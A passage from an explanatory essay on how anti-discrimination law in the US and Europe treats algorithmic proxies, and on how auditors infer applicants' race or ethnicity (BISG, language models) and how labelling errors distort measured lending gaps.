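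The CFPB also removed the effects test from its official comment on credit scoring. It kept the statement that scoring systems generally treat all applicants objectively and so avoid disparate treatment, but that such treatment could still occur if a loan officer also uses personal discretion. This fairly describes a short scorecard whose variables someone chose and can defend. With hundreds of inputs, "objectively" may mean only that the same formula applies to everyone, which was also true of the St George's program.

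Several commenters objected that intent is especially hard to prove with AI models. The bureau replied that neutral policies remain unlawful if they are proxies or pretexts for discrimination. It added that liability for effects might burden AI developers and hinder wider access to credit, and that Congress had chosen the limit in any case. These replies do not answer the objection, which was about proxies that nobody chose.

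A model has no intentions, so the rule must refer to those of the people who build or use it. A developer who tells an algorithm to predict loan default, and never learns that it has reconstructed applicants' sex, has not designed a proxy with the intention of disadvantaging anyone. A lender that unknowingly uses the model has not applied a proxy with that intention either. An unnoticed proxy is therefore lawful under the new rule, but in Britain it could be direct discrimination if it overlapped exactly with the protected ground.

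### A lender that knows and keeps the proxy

Now suppose the lender tests its model, discovers the proxy and keeps using it. The leading American case on whether knowing about a disparity amounts to intent is *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), about a state law that preferred military veterans for civil service jobs. More than 98% of the state's veterans were men, and legislators knew that the law would hurt women. The Supreme Court upheld the law because a discriminatory purpose means choosing or reaffirming a policy "because of", not merely "in spite of", its effect on a group. *Feeney* interpreted the Constitution, but Judge Lin's ruling that Workday's alleged knowledge of a disparity did not amount to intent follows similar reasoning.

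The CFPB's own rule could help a borrower. ECOA lets courts consider how far a violation was intentional when they set punitive damages, and commenters argued that some violations must therefore be unintentional. The bureau answered that the statute's wording may refer to degrees of intent, such as purposeful and knowing conduct, and that even reckless disregard for the law is a form of intentional behaviour. A borrower could argue that if knowing conduct is intentional for that purpose, knowingly applying a proxy should be too. The lender would reply that knowing about an effect differs from knowingly treating someone worse because of their sex, and *Feeney* supports this distinction.

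The result should depend on why the variable predicts default. If time in the job predicts default for both sexes, a lender that keeps the variable does so despite its effect on women. But if shoe size predicted default only through its link with sex, a lender that knew this and kept the variable would be using it because it reveals sex, and would gain accuracy by charging men more. The lender need not dislike men, just as the employer in *Manhart* had nothing against women. A judge could follow that ruling to find the intention that the credit rule requires, though none has yet done so.

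Such a test gives lenders a reason not to check their models for disparate impact. The CFPB expects them to save money they now spend on this testing and auditing, and it declined requests to confirm that they may still estimate applicants' groups to check their own compliance. Two of the plaintiffs challenging the rule, BLDS and SolasAI, sell that kind of analysis. According to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the two firms have already lost work as lenders adapt. They have an interest in claiming this, but the bureau itself predicted that lenders would spend less on such work. Mortgage lenders and lenders in states with strict laws still have good reason to test their models.

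In Europe, ignorance of a proxy is a weaker defence, and knowledge of one has different legal effects. The judgment in *CHEZ* covers practices that a company introduces or keeps for reasons relating to ethnic origin. It could therefore cover a bank that found a proxy for ethnicity and kept it because of what it revealed. If the bank kept a loosely related variable for other reasons, the discrimination would remain indirect, but the bank would struggle to argue that the variable was necessary if it had found an equally good alternative in its own tests.

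A 2020 Italian case concerned Deliveroo's algorithm, which lowered the ranking of riders who missed booked shifts, whether they had overslept, fallen ill or gone on strike. *Counterfactual fairness* reports that the company did protect riders' scores after an accident at work or a fault in the platform. The court in Bologna inferred from these exceptions that ignoring other reasons for absence was a deliberate decision, not a technical limit, but it still classed the discrimination as indirect.

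### Cases that would settle the question

The simplest test case in Europe would involve a hiring tool like Amazon's. A graduate of a women's college would show that the model had marked her down for attending it, and the employer would reply that nobody had chosen that criterion. If the European Court of Justice ruled for her, it would establish that direct discrimination can occur even if no person chose the criterion. The ruling would not settle how the court would treat a proxy that overlaps 90% with a protected group, or one that combines forty variables. To settle that, someone would have to bring a case like the 144 minority applicants', with enough access to the model to show which variables it had combined.

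A French dispute raises a similar issue about disability. In October 2024, fifteen organisations asked the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, to stop the family-benefits agency from using an algorithm to choose whom to audit. They say the algorithm gives higher scores to people who work while receiving the allowance for disabled adults. Only disabled people can get that allowance, so the overlap is as exact as in *James*, even though most disabled people do not receive it. But the EU's equality directives protect disabled people only at work, so a ruling for the organisations would have to rest on other law.

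In the US, the fair housing groups' lawsuit will at least test whether ECOA covers discriminatory effects. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the parties will file their last written arguments on 12 January 2027, and predicts that the losing side will appeal. If the groups win on that point, borrowers will seldom need to prove intent. If they lose, the meaning of "applied with the intention" will matter much more, and this lawsuit is unlikely to settle it. That would take a case in which a lender found a proxy like shoe size in its own tests and kept using it. The borrower would first have to obtain those tests, and in *Mobley* the magistrate judge let Workday withhold its bias-testing data as privileged.

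## How well group membership can be recorded or inferred

Anyone who obtains a lender's bias tests also needs to know how the lender determined each applicant's group. A test that compares groups needs a group label for each person, or at least a probability of membership. Testers can ask people, look them up in official records, judge them by appearance, or estimate membership from other data. These methods often put the same person in different groups.

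### Asking, looking up and judging by eye

Self-report is the usual standard for religion, ethnicity and sexual orientation, because people know these things about themselves at least as well as anyone else does. But some people skip the question, especially if they fear the answer will be used against them, and they may differ from the people who answer.

Official records work well for age and legal sex. They work less well for ethnicity, which many governments do not record, so statisticians use proxies. Statistics Netherlands, for example, classifies residents by where they and their parents were born, so it counts a grandchild of Surinamese migrants as Dutch even if landlords treat her as a foreigner.

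Lebanon records each voter's religious sect. When a woman marries, she keeps her surname and sect, but the state moves her registration to her husband's home locality, where she votes on his list. Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, found 10.1% of women on another sect's list, compared with 1.5% of men. Counting a locality's sects by its lists can therefore give the wrong totals.

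Observers sometimes perceive a person's race differently from how that person reports it, but a landlord who discriminates also relies on what he sees. For that reason Airbnb, the home-rental company, measures perceived race. An outside contractor judges guests' race from their photos and first names, and the company compares booking rates. In 2021, guests whom the contractor perceived as Black succeeded in 91.4% of their attempts to book in the US, compared with 94.1% for those perceived as white. Hosts could see first names when they decided on a request, but since late 2018 Airbnb has shown them a guest's photo only after they accept. The contractor may therefore have perceived some guests' race differently from the hosts. Perceived race is even less suitable for a classifier that doesn't use images of faces.

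### How the boxes shape the answer

The US census counted 9 million people as belonging to two or more races in 2010 and 33.8 million in 2020. The increase was too fast to be explained by changes in families alone. The Census Bureau had also added space for people to write in their origins and changed how it coded the answers. The sociologists Paul Starr and Christina Pao showed in 2024 that the new procedure counted many people who had ticked only one race as multiracial, because they wrote in an origin that the bureau did not classify under that race.

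Discrimination against a group can go undetected when records have no category for that group. Until 2024, the US government's standard categories counted people from the Middle East and North Africa as white. If a lender refused Lebanese Americans more often than other applicants counted as white, a test using those categories would not have detected it. The 2024 revision gave people from the region their own category. Similarly, the census of England and Wales had no box for Roma until 2021, when about 100,000 people ticked it. An employer that still uses the older census categories cannot find out how it treats Roma people.

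### Estimating race from a surname and an address

Most American states do not ask voters for their race when they register, as *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026) points out, and most American lenders may not ask borrowers. Researchers and regulators therefore estimate it, usually by Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which health researchers developed in the 2000s. For a person with surname s who lives in area g, the probability of belonging to group r is

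P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

Here P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, and P(g | r) is the share of the whole group that lives in that area. The sum runs over all groups r′, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose there are only two groups, A and B, and 60% of people with an applicant's surname belong to A. From her surname alone, the odds that she belongs to A are 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. Eight of every 100,000 members of A live in her area, compared with two of every 100,000 members of B. A member of A is therefore four times as likely to live there, which raises the odds to 6 to 1, a probability of 6 ÷ 7, or about 86%. This can be true even if most people in the area belong to B. If B is ten times as large as A nationally, the area has 20 members of B for every 8 members of A.

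The formula assumes that surname and address are independent within each group. Xin, Hooker and Huang note in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) that relatives who share a surname often live near each other, which breaks this assumption. The method is also less accurate for rare surnames, because the Census Bureau publishes only surnames that at least 100 people have. Standard BISG gives everyone with an unlisted surname the same generic starting probability. In *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026), Dasanaike and Imai propose replacing it with a prediction from a language-processing model trained on the listed surnames.

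### How often the estimate is right

A common variant, BIFSG, adds first names. Xin and colleagues compared its top prediction for 1.85 million North Carolina voters with the race each had reported. The percentages below come from their counts.

| | Share of the group that BIFSG found | Share of people given the label who belong to the group |
|---|---|---|
| White | 91% | 86% |
| Black | 65% | 74% |
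| Hispanic | 79% | 74% |
| Asian | 57% | 67% |
| Other | 13% | 20% |

The method classified 81% of all voters correctly, but labelling everyone white would have been correct for 67%. The method misclassified about a third of Black voters, most of them as white.

Overall accuracy depends heavily on who is in the file. *STRATA* (2025) puts BISG's accuracy on Florida voters at about 85%. Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, measured 68% on a Florida sample with equal numbers of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters. The method classifies white voters relatively well, and they make up a much smaller share of that sample than of the full file.

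Large language models do better on the same sample, according to *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (Dasanaike, 2026). Dasanaike gave each model a person's name and location and a list of categories, with no examples to learn from. The table shows the share of each group that each of three methods identified.

| Florida voters | BISG, surname only | BISG with first and middle names | Gemini 3.0 Flash |
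|---|---|---|---|
| White | 86.8% | 91.5% | 88.4% |
| Black | 48.8% | 67.0% | 81.7% |
| Hispanic | 88.8% | 93.1% | 92.3% |
| Asian | 48.5% | 60.4% | 72.8% |

Language models improve on BISG most for Black voters, whose surnames overlap most with those of white voters. BISG relies on their addresses instead, so it often labels Black people in wealthy neighbourhoods as white. Language models roughly halved this link between income and error for Black voters in North Carolina, Alabama and South Carolina. The models had probably not memorised voters' recorded race, since they also outperformed BISG in Alabama and South Carolina, which never post their voter files publicly.

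Not every model is this good. Of the 35 that Dasanaike tested, 30 beat surname-only BISG in all four states, but at the lowest reasoning setting only Gemini 3.8 Flash beat the version that also uses first and middle names in all four. More reasoning sometimes made classifications worse. With high reasoning, GPT-5.4 mini labelled 91% of a balanced sample as white.

These models also work in countries without official surname tables, if names there reveal the group. In Lebanon, Gemini 3.0 Flash recognised 97% of Armenian Orthodox voters but only 34% of Greek Catholics, whose names resemble those of other Christians. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) instead extends BISG to such countries using lists of names for each group. In Lebanon, it correctly classified 89% of women on their own sect's list but only 29% of women on another sect's list, because it relied partly on their husbands'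 locality.

### How wrong labels change a measured gap

An auditor can use the probabilities to give each person the most likely label, or any label whose probability passes a threshold. Alternatively, the auditor can split each person between groups, so that the applicant with an 86% probability of belonging to A counts as 0.86 of a member of A and 0.14 of a member of B.

Both can be wrong in any direction. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans from each of two districts. Members of group A make up 80% of applicants in the first district and 20% in the second, and the auditor knows only where each applicant lives. The table shows how many percentage points lower A's approval rate is than group B's at three invented lenders.

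| Approval rates | True gap | Gap with most likely labels | Gap with probability weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups 50% in the first district and 80% in the second | 18 | 30 | 18 |
| A 50% and B 80% in both districts | 30 | 18 | 11 |
| First district: A 70%, B 90%. Second district: A 20%, B 60% | 6 | −22 | −13 |

The third lender approves members of A less often in both districts. Either method would still make it appear to favour them, because most of them live in the first district, where the lender approves both groups more often.

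In *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018), Chen, Kallus and colleagues compared threshold-based labels with probability weights on real mortgage applications, using only location to infer group membership. The labels overstated the gap between groups, and the weights understated it. Lowering the threshold tended to reduce the overstatement, so an auditor's choice of threshold can change the finding.

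McCartan and colleagues show in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) that more accurate probabilities do not solve this unless they are perfect. Weighting gives the right answer if race is unrelated to the outcome once the auditor accounts for surname, address and the other recorded facts. The first lender meets this condition because it treats both groups alike within each district, but the second does not. Weighting is least reliable when a lender discriminates directly, which is when an audit matters most. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues cite a proof in *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) that weighting must understate the gap in loans when Black people are less likely than their white counterparts to get one.

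In real data, errors occur in both directions at once. Xin and colleagues matched their voters to average car insurance quotes by postal area, age and sex, all for a driver with the same car and a clean record. By self-reported race, premiums were $2.66 a month higher for Black voters than for white voters. If the wrong labels had only mixed the groups together, the gap would have shrunk to $1.71. People labelled Black would have averaged $2.08 above the true white average, because about a fifth of them were white, and people labelled white would have averaged $0.37 above it, because some of them were not white.

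The gap the researchers measured with estimated labels was larger, at $3.42. BIFSG tends to assign people to the most common group in their area, and premiums also differed between those areas. The estimated labels made the gap smaller for Asian and Hispanic voters. STRATA cites a study of small-business lending in which such errors distorted approval gaps by up to 43%.

### Women who take a husband's surname

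Inferring ethnicity from names can also distort comparisons between men and women of the same ethnic group when it misses more of the women. Dasanaike's study of surnames covers more than 38 million voters in the six states that record race. BIFSG correctly classified 65% of Asian men but only 55% of Asian women, and 86% of Hispanic men but 79% of Hispanic women. Much of the difference comes from women who took the surname of a husband from another group. Among Asian women in North Carolina who had done so, BIFSG recognised 13.5% as Asian from their current surname and 40.1% from their earlier one.

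The women the method misses differ from other Asian women. Among those registered with either main party, 35% of Asian women with a white partner were Democrats, compared with 52% of those with an Asian partner. This violates an assumption of BIRDiE, McCartan and colleagues' own correction for BISG, that surnames have no connection with the outcome once race and address are known. As a result, BIRDiE estimated the difference in Democratic registration between Asian women and Asian men at 9.4 points, when the true figure was 5.2. An auditor looking for discrimination against Asian women in lending could make the same kind of mistake if women who marry outside their race also have different incomes.

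One correction removed most of that error by using maiden names where voters had recorded them as middle names and ignoring the shared surname otherwise. But it made an estimate for Black voters worse, because their surnames do provide useful information.

### European rules on sensitive data

European law restricts the data that auditors can use to identify groups. Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans the processing of "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. The notes to the EU AI Act's *Article 4a* list these categories as racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade-union membership, health, sex life, sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data that identify a person. Sex and age are not on the list, so a European lender can test for sex discrimination under the ordinary data-protection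 rules but needs an exception to test for ethnic discrimination. Explicit consent is one exception, but it must be freely given, and a person who needs a loan may not feel free to refuse.

Estimating ethnicity does not avoid the ban in Article 9. A Lithuanian law required officials to declare their interests, and the authorities published the declarations online. Van Bael & Bellis' *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data* explains that the name of an official's partner could reveal the official's sexual orientation. In *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), case C-184/20, the European Court of Justice held that Article 9 covers such data too. The test, as quoted in Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*, is whether data are "liable indirectly to reveal sensitive information". A BISG estimate, which is designed to reveal ethnicity, would surely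 qualify. It is less clear whether an ordinary customer list would, although surnames also hint at ethnicity.

Article 10(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act created a narrow exception that let firms developing high-risk AI systems process special categories of personal data to detect and correct bias in those systems. When the European Commission proposed widening the exception, the EU's data-protection bodies asked in January 2026 for clear limits and a strict necessity requirement, according to the National Law Review.

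The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, deleted Article 10(5) and inserted Article 4a. The new article also covers providers of other AI systems and deployers, the organisations that use a system. It keeps the requirement of strict necessity. Nobody may use the data if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would suffice. The firm must pseudonymise the data, restrict and document access, give no other party access, delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, and record why it needed the data.

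Article 4a permits these newly covered firms to test for bias but does not require it. Providers of high-risk systems must look for bias, a duty that will apply to credit scoring and recruitment from 2 December 2027, according to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Ceccon and colleagues found in 2025 that the law did not specify any method for doing so.

### What American lenders may ask

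In the United States, mortgage lenders must ask applicants for their race and ethnicity and report the answers. If someone who applies in person declines to answer, the lender's staff must record what they infer from the applicant's appearance or surname. Xin and colleagues explain that the regulation implementing ECOA generally bars lenders from collecting this information for car loans, credit cards and other non-mortgage credit. The ban is meant to keep loan officers from using the information, but it also prevents lenders from directly checking whether their results differ by race or ethnicity. The regulation has long made an exception for lenders that test themselves.

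Regulators used BISG to estimate missing race data. In 2013 the CFPB and the Justice Department ordered Ally, a large car lender, to pay $80 million to borrowers over discriminatory prices, in a case that relied on estimated race. Republican staff of the House financial services committee called the method "junk science" in 2015. The criticism had some basis, since estimated labels can inflate a gap between groups, but they can also hide one, so the method's errors do not consistently favour regulators or lenders.

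Lenders still estimate race for their own tests. Sharma points out that such estimates make each group's share of the people with a given feature look closer to its share of the whole population, so a variable that reveals ethnicity looks like a weaker proxy than it is. He suggests lowering the threshold in his proxy test to compensate.

### Privacy, misuse and the cost of not knowing

People have reason to fear these records. Dutch population registers listed residents' religion before the Second World War, and the German occupiers used them to find Jews. They murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jewish population. Misuse in peacetime is more common. The Dutch tax office, for example, used records of nationality to decide whom to suspect of fraud. A promise to use data only for testing gives little protection if a later manager or government can break it.

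Another objection to statistical estimates is that they assign people an identity they did not choose and usually cannot correct. An Asian woman who has her Irish husband's surname, for example, is recorded as white. This does her little harm if an auditor only adds up totals, but it would harm her if a regulator used the same label to decide who gets compensation. Some people object to any official racial categories, partly because race is a social classification and partly because they fear that recording it will entrench it. French law largely bars racial and ethnic statistics.

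A classifier can still sort people by ethnicity when the form doesn't ask for it, as the St George's program did, but the result is harder for an auditor to see. This mainly harms people with a valid complaint, who may be unable to prove it. In *Mobley*, Workday is already using the lack of recorded ages against the plaintiffs.

The privacy objection is strongest against a permanent register with names attached, and much weaker against a temporary sample that the decision-makers never see and the auditor deletes afterwards. The Dutch tax office could have made little use of such a sample.

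### Trusted third parties and sample surveys

If an outside body keeps applicants' ethnicity labels, a lender can have its decisions tested for bias without seeing those labels. Xin and colleagues cite a 2023 proposal for such intermediaries by Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Applicants could tell the intermediary their ethnicity, and the lender would send it each decision under a code instead of a name. The intermediary would match the two files, calculate approval and error rates, and return only each group's rates. The lender could then learn, for example, that it refuses too many Black applicants without learning which applicants are Black. The intermediary would leave out groups so small that their rates would identify someone.

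The arrangement needs a body that both sides trust, and a leak there could expose the customers of many firms at once. In the EU it also fits badly with Article 4a, which forbids giving other parties access to the data. A lender relying on that article apparently could not give its customers' ethnicity data to an independent auditor. This privacy safeguard therefore favours testing by the lender itself, which has the strongest motive to conceal bad results. An intermediary collecting the answers itself might need another legal basis, such as explicit consent.

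Sample surveys need far fewer records. In France, the national survey *Trajectories and Origins* asks people where their parents were born and whether they have experienced discrimination, so researchers can study the descendants of migrants without a register of ethnicity. A lender could likewise invite a random sample of applicants to answer a few questions after its decision. The main danger is that refused applicants don't reply. If half of approved applicants reply, whether Black or white, but only a tenth of refused Black applicants and a third of refused white applicants do, the survey will make the lender look fairer to Black applicants than it is. The lender knows whom it refused, so it can tell if they reply less often and give their replies more weight, provided that enough of them reply.

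### The accuracy an audit needs

Overall accuracy is the wrong target. Suppose again that there are only two groups, and that mistakes in the labels have no connection with the outcome within each group. Let p be the share of people labelled A who really belong to A, and q the same share for B. Then

measured gap = true gap × (p + q − 1)

With the North Carolina figures for Black and white voters, 74% and 86%, the multiplier is 0.6. A lender that approves 38% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants has a ratio of 0.76 and fails the four-fifths guideline. If an auditor used labels with those accuracy figures, the rates would appear to be about 41% and 48%, and the lender would pass with a ratio of 0.85. The auditor would also need about 2.8 times as many people to detect the smaller gap as reliably. To preserve nine-tenths of the true gap, p and q would have to average 95%.

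That standard is hardest to meet for small minorities. If a group makes up 3% of applicants, and a method labels 80% of its members and 2% of everyone else as belonging to it, only about 55% of the people labelled are members.

An auditor who knows p and q can correct the measured gap by dividing it by the multiplier, but only if the classification errors are unrelated to the outcome. In North Carolina they were related, which is why the measured gap for Black voters grew when the formula predicts that it would shrink. Margins of error do not reliably reveal this problem. Dasanaike calculated intervals from the probabilities of a classifier trained on a language model's labels. The intervals contained the true racial gap for five of twelve measures of turnout and income and for none of six measures of party registration.

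The auditor therefore needs self-reports from at least a sample of the same applicants, both to measure the gap directly and to check what errors the estimated labels contain. Ferrara proposes stating the smallest disparity that a test could detect for a group of a given size. With approval rates near 38% and 50%, a conventional test on 100 self-reports from each group would usually detect only gaps of about 20 points or more. With 1,000 from each group, it would usually detect a gap of about 6 points, half the 12-point gap that this lender could conceal by using estimated labels.
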